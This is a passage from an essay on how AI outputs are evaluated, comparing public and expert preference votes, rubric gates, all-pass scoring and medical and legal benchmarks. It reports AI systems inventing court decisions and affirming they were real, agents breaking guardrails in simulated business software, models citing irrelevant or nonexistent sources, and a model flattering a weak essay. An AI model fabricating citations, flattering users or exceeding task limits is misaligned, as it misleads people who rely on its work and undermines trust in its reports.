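Specialists sometimes agree with the public. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures the personality traits that people's votes encourage in models, compared expert and non-expert annotators on another set of answers. Both groups favoured similar traits, but to different degrees. AI annotators favoured the same traits more strongly than any of the humans did.

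Developers also learn little about how to improve a model from knowing which output people preferred. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), five professional copy-editors marked the words that made a text seem like "slop", a common term for low-quality AI writing. Each editor examined the same ten news articles and ten short answers to questions. An article of about 870 words took them 10 to 15 minutes, and a 55-word passage took 4 to 7. Most of their disagreements were about labelling and terminology, not about which words were at fault.

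With marks like these, an evaluator can see that a text is fine apart from one empty introduction. The editors could also mark a phrase even if they did not consider the whole text slop. Five editors and 20 texts are too few to rank models, but a company could run a similar review on its own documents in a day or two.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a way to use such comments. A model finds clichés, repetition and other weak passages in a draft, then rewrites each one. The researchers also trained models to score writing quality. These models beat the alternatives by almost 10% but left much room for improvement. The researchers then asked professional writers to compare the results, because a higher score from a program is not enough to show that the prose is better.

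Automated judges can be badly wrong about professional writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of academic literature reviews first, but an automated judge scored them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. On the usual scale, this gap would mean that a human draft wins about once in 280,000 comparisons. The judge's scores correlated moderately with the experts' (0.55) on whether a review covered the expected papers, but the judge was poor at telling sound analysis from plausible mistakes. The researchers suspect that it mistook fluent, model-like prose for quality.

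### Register and house style

A text can be well written and still have the wrong register. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their own writing. The edited texts contained five times as many contractions (such as "don't") as the drafts, but participants often left in words typical of AI writing. They seem to have cared more about sounding informal than about hiding the model's involvement.

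The same edit would be a mistake in some documents. Contractions suit an email to a colleague, but writers normally avoid them in a formal termination notice to a supplier. If a model learned from these participants to use more contractions everywhere, its emails would improve, but its termination notices would be too informal.

House style is easier to measure because somebody has usually written it down. A program can check the date format, the spelling of the company's name and the number of pages. It can also check whether the output is a Word document, as the brief required, or a PDF. GDPval's graders saw many failures of this kind. A program can confirm that a letter has no bullets, but somebody at the firm has to decide whether it sounds like one the firm would send.

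The model needs the style guide too. Otherwise the evaluation measures whether it can guess the firm's preferences. If the model follows the guide when given it, the firm can solve the problem by attaching the guide to every request, but if the model ignores it, an editor will have to correct the output every time.

The usefulness of a document's presentation requires a different test, because a document can follow every rule and still be hard to use. An evaluator could put the same termination advice into two layouts, give each one to several sales directors and measure how long they take to find the delivery method. The content is identical, so any difference in speed comes from the layout. If the directors prefer the layout that slows them down, that layout is persuasive without being useful.

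A similar experiment could show how much good presentation helps a wrong note win votes. The evaluator would prepare a correct note and a wrong one, each in a plain and a polished version, and assign the versions to readers at random. If the wrong note wins more votes when polished, the polish caused the increase. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, because it could not establish cause from its existing data.

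Some task-based evaluations, such as AA-Briefcase, already grade presentation separately from content. With separate grades, a lawyer could see that output A is attractive but wrong, and that output B is plain and incomplete. Their combined scores might be about the same, even though A would take much longer to fix.

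## Domain constraints that other merits cannot offset

Evaluators who grade presentation and content separately still have to combine the grades. If they simply add them, the points output A earns for its attractive layout can offset those it lost for getting the notice period wrong, and for some failures that offset makes no sense.

Those failures breach domain constraints. The termination note breaches one if it doesn't tell the sales director to use registered post, however clear it is otherwise. The one-page limit is an ordinary quality criterion, because the lawyer might accept a page and a half in return for a better explanation. A friendly opening is only a preference, because the director may enjoy it but the note works without it.

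One way to tell a constraint from a quality criterion is to ask whether a competent professional would accept a failure to meet it in exchange for an improvement elsewhere. The answer can depend on the job. Length is usually a quality criterion, but it becomes a constraint when a court refuses filings over a page limit.

Each profession has its own constraints:

- In medicine, a treatment plan must not include penicillin for a patient with a severe allergy to it.
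- In accounting, a company that receives £12,000 on 1 December for a year of service can normally count only about £1,000 of it as December revenue. A report that counts all of it misstates the company's results, even if every sum is right.
- In software, a code change must not publish the password to the customer database.
- In law, a court filing must not cite decisions that do not exist.

### Invented court decisions

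Lawyers have broken the last of these rules by relying on a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a submission citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find them. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said yes.

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had made matters worse by standing by the decisions after the court questioned them.

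Someone comparing that submission with a more honest one might well have preferred the first, because it seemed to have more legal support. They would have had to look up the cases to discover the problem.

### Three scores for one memo

In a hypothetical example, the supplier disputes the termination, and the company's lawyer asks a model for a two-page memo on the company's legal position. The evaluator uses ten equally weighted criteria and treats two of them as domain constraints: the notice terms must be right, and every cited decision must exist. The memo meets nine criteria, but one of the decisions it cites is invented.

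The evaluator could score it in three ways:

- A weighted average gives credit for each criterion that the output meets.
- A gate gives zero if the output breaches a domain constraint, and otherwise gives the weighted average.
- All-pass counts the output as a success only if it meets every criterion.

The table also shows what would happen if all the decisions were real but the memo ran to three pages:

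| The memo's only flaw | Weighted average | Gate | All-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented decision | 90% | 0% | Fail |
| One page too long | 90% | 90% | Fail |

The weighted average gives the same score to a memo that cites an invented decision, which could get the lawyer fined, and a memo that is a page too long. Giving citations more weight helps only a little. If they were worth 30% of the total, the memo with the invented decision would still score 70%, the same as a memo with no invented citations but several small faults. The gate separates the first two memos, while all-pass penalizes the extra page as heavily as the invented decision.

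A gate can still hide how often a model breaks a constraint. Suppose two models each write 100 memos. Model P writes 90 perfect ones and invents a court decision in each of the other ten. Model Q never invents anything, but its memos are always a page too long. P scores higher on the weighted average (99% to 90%) and on all-pass (90% to zero). With the gate, they tie at 90%. None of the three rules ranks Q first, although a lawyer with no time to check every citation would probably choose it. The evaluator should also publish the share of outputs that breach a constraint, which is 10% for P and zero for Q.

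### A gate for business software

AutomationBench-AA uses a gate to score AI agents that work across a company's software. Zapier, which connects business applications, developed the benchmark's 657 tasks from common patterns of use (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing AutomationBench-AA*, 2026). The agents work in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce, and the benchmark automatically checks the resulting data.

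Each check is either an objective or a guardrail. An objective is something the agent has to make true, and a guardrail is something that is already true and has to stay that way. If the task were to refund one customer, an objective might be that the refund is recorded, and a guardrail might be that no other customer's balance changes. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

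In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives in Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* but scored only 48.6%. Every model broke guardrails, with averages ranging from 0.46 times per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon ranked first, with 94% of objectives completed and a score of 79.3%.

The gap between those last two figures suggests that the model broke at least one guardrail in about 16% of tasks, assuming it completed objectives equally well whether or not it broke one. A company that saw only the 94% would not expect to have to undo the model's work so often.

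Counting violations alone would also be misleading. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B, which are small and fairly old, had among the lowest violation rates in November, at 0.00 per task. They probably broke no rules because they did very little. AutomationBench-AA does not reward this, because an agent that completes no objectives scores zero even if it breaks no rules.

Like a rubric, a gate misses any failure its author overlooked, such as an agent emailing a customer's details to a stranger. It also gives a misfiled message the same zero as a deleted customer account if guardrails prohibit both.

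Other evaluations also combine a gate with a rubric. In FrontierCode, the essential criteria are blocking checks. Artificial Analysis's version of the Legal Agent Benchmark, which was created by the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. It checks every deliverable against the source documents and gives no credit to one that contains a material hallucination (an invented statement that matters to the work), even if the deliverable meets every criterion.

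### Why all-pass scores are so low

Suppose a model meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time, and its failures are independent. Its chance of meeting all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

With 20 criteria, the chance falls to about 36%. To pass 90% of tasks with ten criteria, the model would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

Real failures are rarely independent. A model that misreads a contract will probably fail several criteria at once, so the same number of failures affects fewer outputs. In this example, the model would pass 95% of tasks if its failures always occurred together, but only 50% if no output ever had more than one. The average share of criteria met is 95% in every case, so readers need both that average and the share of tasks passed.

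*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 100 questions that professionals wrote about PDFs from their own work, such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. The researchers work for Surge AI, the company that criticised Arena's voters.

Many of the failures resemble output A's. Models quoted sections of property deeds that a later amendment had replaced. When asked whether an insurance policy covered a collision with a motor home that somebody lived in, they relied on the main coverage clause and missed the exclusions. The clauses they cited were real, but other clauses decided the question, so a reader who checked only that the quotations were genuine would have accepted the answers.

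In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* listed 33.4% as the best all-pass rate, for Gemini 4 Neon. A model can fail two thirds of the tasks while meeting most of the criteria, because missing one criterion fails the whole task. The 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. If failures were independent and equally likely on every criterion, a model could get this result by meeting each criterion about 92% of the time.

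In one published example, about a group of inherited connective tissue disorders, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of the 11 criteria (90.9%) but failed the task because it listed a related condition as a separate subtype, contrary to the rubric. This mistake would probably be acceptable to a student but might not be to a geneticist writing a diagnosis. Under all-pass grading, evaluators do not have to decide which mistakes are serious, but every criterion becomes a domain constraint, including those that no professional would treat as one.

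The result also depends on how finely the author divides the rubric. In the same example, soft skin, stretchy skin and easy bruising are separate criteria. Combining them would not change what a complete answer has to contain, but it would give the grader fewer chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of the criteria that an output met, a perfect model would fail about 23% of tasks with 13 criteria.

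Garre and colleagues kept only questions on which at least two leading models had made a major error. They acknowledge that the pass rates therefore don't represent professional document work in general. An ordinary question about a lease may be much easier.

Three of the researchers, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), later applied the same rule to spreadsheets in *GDP.xlsx*, testing 20 model configurations on 70 workplace requests. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. Some criteria require a list to be complete and contain nothing extra. That is sensible for a request such as "find every unpaid invoice", because missing one could leave a supplier unpaid.

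### HealthBench and the worst answer

A model can pass a test once and fail it the next time, because its answers to the same question vary. A worst-case measure deals with this by running the same prompt several times and keeping the lowest score. If a model gives a safe answer 99% of the time, the chance that 16 independent answers include at least one unsafe one is

1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15%

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), scores fell by a third when HealthBench's developers measured worst-case performance, and models still did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing context.

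Those results are for models from early 2025 and before. Later that year, OpenAI measured errors in HealthBench's urgent situations and found a rate of 20.6% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5-thinking. At the lower rate, a service that answered 10,000 such questions a day would still make about 40 errors daily.

*InclusionMed* (2026), an open project to evaluate medical AI, left the original HealthBench out of its index because its scores no longer separated current models well enough. The index includes HealthBench Professional instead, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions and a physician-written rubric for each. The project published results for its ten highest-ranked models in November:

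| Category | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 51.3 | 69.1 | 82.0 |
| Clinical decision-making | 41.9 | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 21.0 | 48.8 | 62.5 |

All ten models scored highest on communicating with patients. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 78.3 there but 36.4 on safety and ethics, so judging it by communication alone would give far too good an impression. GPT-6 Astra had the highest safety score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the lowest, although it came sixth in the overall index.

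A safety score of 21.0 is a share of rubric points, adjusted for answer length. An answer can lose points without harming anybody, so the score does not mean that 79% of the answers were dangerous. Part of the gap between categories may also reflect differences in difficulty, because they contain different cases.

Each model answered every case eight times, and *InclusionMed* took the mean of all 4,200 grades. A model that gives seven excellent answers and one dangerous one could therefore score higher than a model that gives eight adequate ones. The lowest of the eight grades for each case would be more useful to a hospital, and the project could calculate it without running the models again.

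A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a sound consultation either. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 333 clinician-written tasks, each with a virtual patient, clinical tools and its own success criteria. Diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%, yet the best models succeeded on fewer than 30% of the tasks.

### Clinicians' votes and safety ratings

Graders using a rubric record a breach because it is one of the criteria. Voters are given no criteria, but an expert may still notice the breach and choose the other answer. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) examined whether clinicians' votes are a good guide to safety. They used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) describes a similar platform.

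MOOVE's clinicians also rate the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −2 means a severe failure, such as dangerous advice, and −1 means a notable problem, either a potentially misleading statement or an important omission. Elhassan and colleagues counted both as failures, so a failure rate of 18% doesn't mean 18% of the answers were dangerous.

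More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models. The paper's results table lists 12 of them, in order of preference:

| Model | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Saw images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
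| Pixtral Large | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

Clinicians liked GPT-OSS 120B best, but it also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. DeepSeek-Chat ranked third in preference and had the lowest failure rate. The confidence intervals for the preference scores of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash overlap, yet GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often, a difference that a hospital could not see from the preference ranking alone.

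Failures were also concentrated in a few specialties. Elhassan and colleagues called an answer dangerous if it failed on either harmlessness or accuracy. Of the answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9% were dangerous, compared with 38.2% in pathology, 3.6% in reproductive health and 0.5% in endocrinology. A cardiology department could therefore learn very little from a model's overall rank.

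The researchers then looked at 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician had voted and rated both answers. The contradiction rate, which is how often the clinician chose the answer they had rated lower, was 4.0% for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. The non-informativeness rate, which also counts ties on the criterion, was 46.0% for harmlessness and 39.0% for accuracy. In 19.8% of the comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria, which also included clinical reasoning and handling of uncertainty where those ratings were available.

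### Checking the study's conclusion

Most of the 46.0% is ties. Clinicians rated the two answers equally harmless in 42.0% of the comparisons and voted against the safer answer in 4.0%. In the remaining 54.0%, they chose the safer answer. When clinicians rated one answer safer than the other, they therefore voted for it about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy is about 97%.

This agreement may be partly artificial, because a clinician who has just chosen an answer may rate it more generously. The ties are also a problem for a preference ranking, because if both answers would harm the patient equally, one can still win on clarity and raise its model's score.

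The study's evidence about whole models is weaker. Elhassan and colleagues report correlations of −0.61 and −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the 12 rows of their table give about −0.06 by either method. The missing thirteenth model can't explain the difference, because the rank correlation would stay within about 0.27 of zero wherever that model ranked. A correlation of −0.6 would also undermine the paper's argument, since it would mean that the models clinicians liked best tended to have fewer harmlessness failures.

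A correlation near zero still supports the claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but 12 models are too few to be confident in it. Without GPT-OSS, the rank correlation is −0.38, so the more popular models tend to fail somewhat less often. Among the seven models that saw no images, it is +0.21, so the more popular models tend to fail slightly more often.

The models also faced different cases, as the paper acknowledges. Five models had to interpret images, including the electrocardiograms that produced so many failures. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Chat saw no images, so images can't explain the gap between them, but the mix of specialties might. The rate of harmlessness failures was 31.2% in pathology and 1.4% in reproductive health. Suppose two equally safe models handled only these two specialties and failed at those rates. If pathology made up 56% of one model's cases and 12% of the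 other's, their overall failure rates would be about 18% and 5%, the same as those of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Chat. The paper does not give each model's mix of specialties, so readers can't tell how much of the real gap comes from it.

Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. In a separate analysis, the harmlessness failure rate was 22.0% for short cases and 36.9% for long ones, but no model in the main table has a rate above 18.0%. The table's accuracy figures for the two Llama models are probably based on few ratings, since the confidence interval for Llama 3.3's average accuracy extends to 2.32 on a scale that stops at 2.

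Elhassan and colleagues also argue that superficial features influence votes slightly more than safety does. They predicted the votes from different groups of ratings and measured the fit from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Harmlessness and accuracy gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588. All the features together gave only 0.731, so the two groups must overlap a good deal. Completeness is also not really superficial, because a clinician who votes against an answer for leaving out a dangerous drug interaction is voting for safety.

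As a remedy, the researchers propose an adjusted ranking. If a clinician prefers one answer but rates the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers reverse the vote and recalculate the Bradley-Terry scores. They report that this changed the order of the models considerably and that several of the more cautious models moved up.

The adjustment compares the two answers' harmlessness scores but sets no minimum. If both answers are equally dangerous, the vote doesn't change and the winner still gains from it. The adjustment can also reverse a vote between two safe answers because one got +2 for harmlessness and the other +1. At the contradiction rates above, it would reverse at most about 6% of votes.

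The researchers' other recommendation, to report failure rates directly and by specialty, is more useful. A cardiology department could then see how often each model fails on electrocardiograms, if every model had answered the same cases.

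## Whether expert voters solve the problem

MOOVE's clinicians were qualified to recognise dangerous advice, yet the model they liked best also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. Replacing the public with professionals does not automatically make a preference ranking a good guide to fitness. Much depends on what "expert evaluation" means, because people use the term for four different things:

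- The prompt is at an expert's level. For example, it asks whether an amendment to a contract also changes how the company has to give notice.
- The voter is qualified. A practising lawyer chooses between the answers.
- The voter has a stake in the answer. The sales director will act on the note and will have to explain an invalid notice to the company.
- The voter has time to check. Somebody reads the contract and the amendment before voting.

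These don't always go together. A law student who tries an old exam question supplies an expert-level prompt but loses nothing if the answer is wrong. The sales director has a stake but doesn't know that the delivery method matters. A senior lawyer who votes after 20 seconds could easily pick output B without noticing it leaves out registered post.

### Arena's expert prompts

In November 2025 Arena added a ranking for expert-level prompts, which it describes in *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*. Arena gives each prompt, without the answers, to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which classifies it as expert if it reflects a specialist's knowledge or reasoning. About 5.5% of prompts qualify, while Arena's older category for hard prompts covers about a third.

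Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the prompts into 23 fields that Arena adapted from the US government's list of occupations. A prompt can belong to several fields or to none. Eight of the largest fields, including law and medicine, have their own rankings.

The tagging models use only the text of the prompt, and Arena does not verify voters' credentials. One of Arena's examples of an expert prompt is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory, which an economics student might need for an exam. One of its examples of a hard prompt that is not expert is a question about how to enforce an adjudication order in India, "in depth with sources", which could easily come from a lawyer. Arena acknowledges that its tags are probably noisier and less strict than the judgement of hired experts.

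Some of Arena's other descriptions are misleading, because a reader could reasonably conclude from them that Arena checks who the experts are. In *Studying the Frontier*, Arena wrote that the ranking includes only the hardest prompts "from expert users". On a help page, Arena (2026) refers to prompts "created by expert contributors".

The tags separate models more clearly. Arena measured the gap between the first and thirtieth models, using the same number of votes for each type of prompt. The gap averaged 56 points for prompts in general, 66 for hard prompts and 84 for expert prompts. At 84 points, the first model should beat the thirtieth in about 62% of battles, compared with 58% at 56 points. Voters therefore agree more about which model is better when the prompts are specialised, but they could still be wrong.

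Two models' scores from December 2025 show how much the choice of prompts can matter:

| Prompts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Claude's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,460 | 1,465 | 49% |
| Expert | 1,545 | 1,440 | 65% |

Somebody who looked only at the general ranking would have considered the two models equal. On expert prompts, voters clearly preferred Claude.

Arena selected prompts, not people, so the differences it attributed to experts' higher standards have a simpler possible explanation. Claude may be better at difficult questions in ways that an ordinary voter can see. The scores could then change as they did even if the same people had voted on both kinds of prompt.

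Both models are now well behind the leaders. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.5 at 54th overall and Grok 4.1 at 69th. In its software and IT ranking that day, they were 45th and 87th, so the type of prompt still affects how they compare.

The choice of ranking matters much less at the top, where the same four models lead both rankings and Gemini 4 Carbon comes first in each. GPT-6 Astra, ranked fifteenth for software, is only 22 points behind the leader and should win about 47% of battles between the two. A software company could learn more by trying several of these models on its own code.

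### Scale AI's professional voters

Scale AI knows more about the voters on Showdown, its preference platform. Contributors get free access to leading models for their own work, and Showdown sometimes shows them two answers to choose between. They can skip a vote or opt out altogether. In a study of the platform, *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took each user's latest job title from their résumé and used a language model to assign it to one of 12 professions. A job title is better evidence of expertise than the wording of a prompt, although a tax lawyer may know little about employment contracts.

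The résumés show that a prompt's topic is a poor guide to who wrote it. In a sample of 583,043 prompts, legal professionals wrote only 3.7% of those on law and policy, and healthcare professionals wrote 11.0% of those on health. Even among prompts about drafting pleadings, motions and briefs, legal professionals wrote only 16.6%. If Arena's users are at all similar to the people who wrote these prompts, people outside the legal profession cast most of the votes in its legal ranking.

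Gu and colleagues then used 108,176 comparisons to test whether people in different professions prefer different models. They fitted two statistical models that predict votes. The simpler one ignores the voter's profession, and the fuller one has 209 extra parameters that let its predictions vary by profession. The likelihood ratio statistic measures how much better the fuller one fits:

LR = 2 × (log L_full − log L_simple)

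Here L is the probability that a statistical model assigns to the votes cast. Even useless extra parameters improve the fit a little, so if profession made no difference, LR would average 209, the number of extra parameters (the "degrees of freedom", or df). It would exceed about 278 only once in a thousand studies.

The researchers tested the effect of profession and got a likelihood-ratio statistic of 392.62. When they also controlled for the prompt's topic, it fell to 304.65 (df = 209, p < 0.001), which is still far too high to be due to chance. But the excess over 209, the average value expected by chance, fell from about 184 to 96, so differences in topic seem to explain roughly half of the apparent effect.

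With enough votes, even a tiny difference between professions would produce a very high LR and a statistically significant result. Here, the fuller model improves the log-likelihood by about 0.0014 per vote (half of 304.65, divided by 108,176 comparisons). If the simpler model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 60%, the fuller one would give them about 60.1%.

That is an average, and profession may matter much more for some models than for others. In 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks, software engineers gave all four versions of Claude 4.5 much higher scores than other users did. That difference matters to a company buying a model for its engineers, even if the average effect is small.

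The engineers may have noticed faults in the code that other people missed. They may also have asked different questions. Technology professionals on Showdown ask more about infrastructure and security, while other people ask more about AI models and spreadsheets. Claude could simply be better at infrastructure. To test these explanations, Scale AI would have to show both groups the same pairs of answers.

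### Translators and crowd workers

Machine translation researchers have compared professionals' and crowd workers' judgements of the same outputs. In 2019, some translation systems appeared to match or outperform humans at WMT, an annual competition. According to *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), professional translators did not carry out the evaluation; crowd workers supplied about two thirds of the judgements and machine translation researchers the rest.

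Research on machine translation had already given reason to doubt crowd judgments. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project covering 11 language pairs, in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professional translators did and made very few corrections.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators assess English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from the 2020 competition. The translators marked each error and its severity, using a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) gives the weights as 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. The score is the average across translators, and lower is better.

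Suppose a fluent translation of the supplier contract changes "60 days" to "90 days", while a clumsy one gets the number right but has three awkward phrases. The fluent translation gets 5 penalty points for its one major error and the clumsy one gets 3 for its awkward phrases, so the clumsy one wins. A reader who never looks at the original would probably choose the fluent one.

Crowd ratings of the 2020 systems correlated weakly with the translators' error scores and ranked the systems quite differently. Many automatic metrics correlated better with the translators' scores than the crowd ratings did.

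The translators' training was only part of the reason. Professional translators' ratings showed a large gap between human and machine translations when they had to mark individual errors, but not when they used simpler rating methods. This suggests that experts who give only an overall impression may miss much of what they would find in a careful check. Error marking has since become the usual standard for testing automatic metrics at WMT, according to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023).

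Chatbot answers are often harder to check than translations, because a translation always has an original to compare it with and a chatbot's advice may not. The scoring also trades serious faults off against trivial ones, so five awkward phrases count as much as one wrong notice period. The method would still transfer easily to work based on documents. A lawyer could check a termination note against the contract and the amendment and mark its errors and omissions.

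### What clinicians on MedArena preferred

MedArena's voters are clinicians, but they vote in much the same way as visitors to Arena. According to *MedArena*, by Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues, the platform checks US clinicians' credentials through their national provider number or their account on Doximity, a professional network. Clinicians elsewhere must also give their credentials, but the platform does not verify them. Using their own questions, 357 clinicians had submitted 1,571 preferences on 12 models by 1 November 2025.

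Clinicians could explain each vote, but they did so for only 153, fewer than one in ten. According to the study's abstract, they cited depth and clarity more often than factual accuracy. In the detailed results, depth and detail made up about a third of the reasons and accuracy about a fifth, with clarity of presentation behind accuracy. The abstract's claim therefore holds only if depth and clarity are counted together.

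These figures do not show that clinicians undervalue accuracy, because accuracy can decide a choice only when one answer is more accurate than the other. A clinician who always puts accuracy first might compare 100 pairs of answers, of which 80 contain two accurate answers and 20 contain only one. The clinician would choose the more detailed or clearer answer in the 80 pairs, and would cite accuracy as the reason for only the other 20 choices.

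A less careful clinician could give the same reasons, so a reader can't use them to judge how carefully the answers were checked. This clinician might check only the 20 pairs that contain something suspicious and assume everything else is correct. If some of the unchecked answers were wrong, choosing the more detailed one would be a mistake.

Some comments show that clinicians did check the answers. One pointed out a reference that apparently did not exist, and another wrote that both models had misread an image of brain tissue. "Depth" can also mean medical substance. One clinician preferred an answer because its instructions covered patients with psoriasis, which may be what made it safe to use. On MOOVE, clinicians nearly always voted for the answer they had rated more accurate, which also suggests that accuracy matters to them when they see a difference.

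MedArena's clinicians took 2.5 minutes per vote on average, but half of the votes took 55 seconds or less. The median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. Two answers of those lengths total about 1,300 words and take around five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, but many probably still skimmed. A cardiologist who skims can notice a wrong drug, but has to look up a cited journal article to find out that it doesn't exist.

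Adjusting for style did not change MedArena's ranking much. The correlation between the scores with and without the adjustment was 0.96, though Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from second to first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third.

The researchers found no significant effect of answer length after controlling for formatting. This is weak evidence that clinicians are less swayed by long answers than the public is, because the confidence interval for the length coefficient (−0.073 to 0.322) includes the 0.249 that LMSYS found on Arena.

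Limiting voting to qualified people also leaves few votes. In neurology, the leading model won 8 of its 13 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. That result is of little use to a neurologist, or to a hospital that wants a separate ranking for each department.

### Scientists who check citations

Other platforms have changed both who votes and what voters do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one of these, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature. They began with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. The site is now open to the public, and it had collected 20,832 votes by January 2026.

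People on SciArena ask their own research questions. The site finds relevant passages from scientific papers and gives the same ones to both models, so neither wins by having a better search engine. It also removes bold type and bullet points from the answers.

SciArena's expert voters seem to notice whether a citation supports the text. Supporting citations increased an answer's chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.155), while irrelevant or contradictory ones reduced it (−0.154). On Search Arena, relevant and irrelevant citations helped by about the same amount (0.29 and 0.27). The number of citations made little difference on SciArena, and length had a smaller effect than on Arena.

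That is encouraging, but a language model labelled which citations were relevant, and some of its labels will be wrong. The two platforms also have different prompts, models and layouts, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, three of the authors checked 150 votes from the public. They could not judge 17 because they did not know the subject well enough. Of the remaining 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong, an error rate of 9%. They appear to have known how each person voted, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

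Expert voters do not always reject answers more often than other voters do. In SciArena, they rejected both answers in only 2.8% of votes, compared with an average of 17.1% in the Arena data from 2023 and 2024. Newer models and a good supply of relevant papers probably account for much of the difference.

*LitReview Arena* describes a more structured vote. Its 105 experts have written AI papers, and the platform matches them to topics they know. For each pair of literature reviews, they vote separately on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research and overall usefulness, and give their reasons. Humans wrote some of the reviews, and AI systems won only 23.0% of the decisive comparisons against these reviews on overall usefulness.

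The separate votes also show where a model falls short, which a single vote for the better draft would not. The published scores imply that a human draft would beat one from GPT-5.2 about 54% of the time on support for claims and 81% of the time on research suggestions. A researcher could sensibly let GPT-5.2 gather the evidence for a review and write the section on future research themselves.

However, the topics came from published surveys rather than from the experts, who knew the field but did not necessarily need the review. SciArena voters who ask about their own research have more reason to care whether the answer is right.

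### Antidote and the month-old question

For its Antidote leaderboard, Surge AI tries to combine expertise, time and a personal stake in the answers. Raters submit prompts from their own past, such as one about a software fault they were stuck on, and grade new answers weeks later, when they often know how the problem turned out. They check citations, run code and can spend hours on a single response. The first edition covers everyday questions, and Surge plans to add medicine, law and engineering.

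One of its examples shows the value of this extra time. A user asked how to repair their dopamine receptors, and a model gave a well-formatted answer with links to medical studies. The links worked, so checking only that they existed would have revealed no problem. The raters, specialists in pharmacology and neuroscience, opened them and found that the studies had nothing to do with the claims.

In the other example, someone who worked in Latham, New York, asked where to live nearby. The rater lived in the area and noticed that most of the restaurants in one answer did not exist. The relevant expertise was local knowledge, which no professional licence would have shown.

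Surge, which sells expert evaluation, launched Antidote with a fierce attack on Arena. The two examples it chose don't show how often careful experts would reverse a public vote. The method is sound in principle, but a buyer would need to know how many people graded each answer and how often they agreed.

Knowing the outcome can also make a rater unfair. Suppose a patient's headache turned out to be an early sign of a rare disease. A doctor who knows this may favour the answer that put the disease first. Judged on the original symptoms alone, the better answer might have started with common causes and listed the signs that should send the patient to hospital. Surge could reduce this problem by asking a second expert, who does not know the outcome, to grade the same answers.

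Having a stake in the answer can also bias a vote. A company desperate to leave a contract may prefer the note that makes termination sound easy. Surge gives the example of a model that calls a hurried essay a masterpiece. Surge says its own raters would penalise the flattery, but a writer hoping for good news has a reason to believe it.

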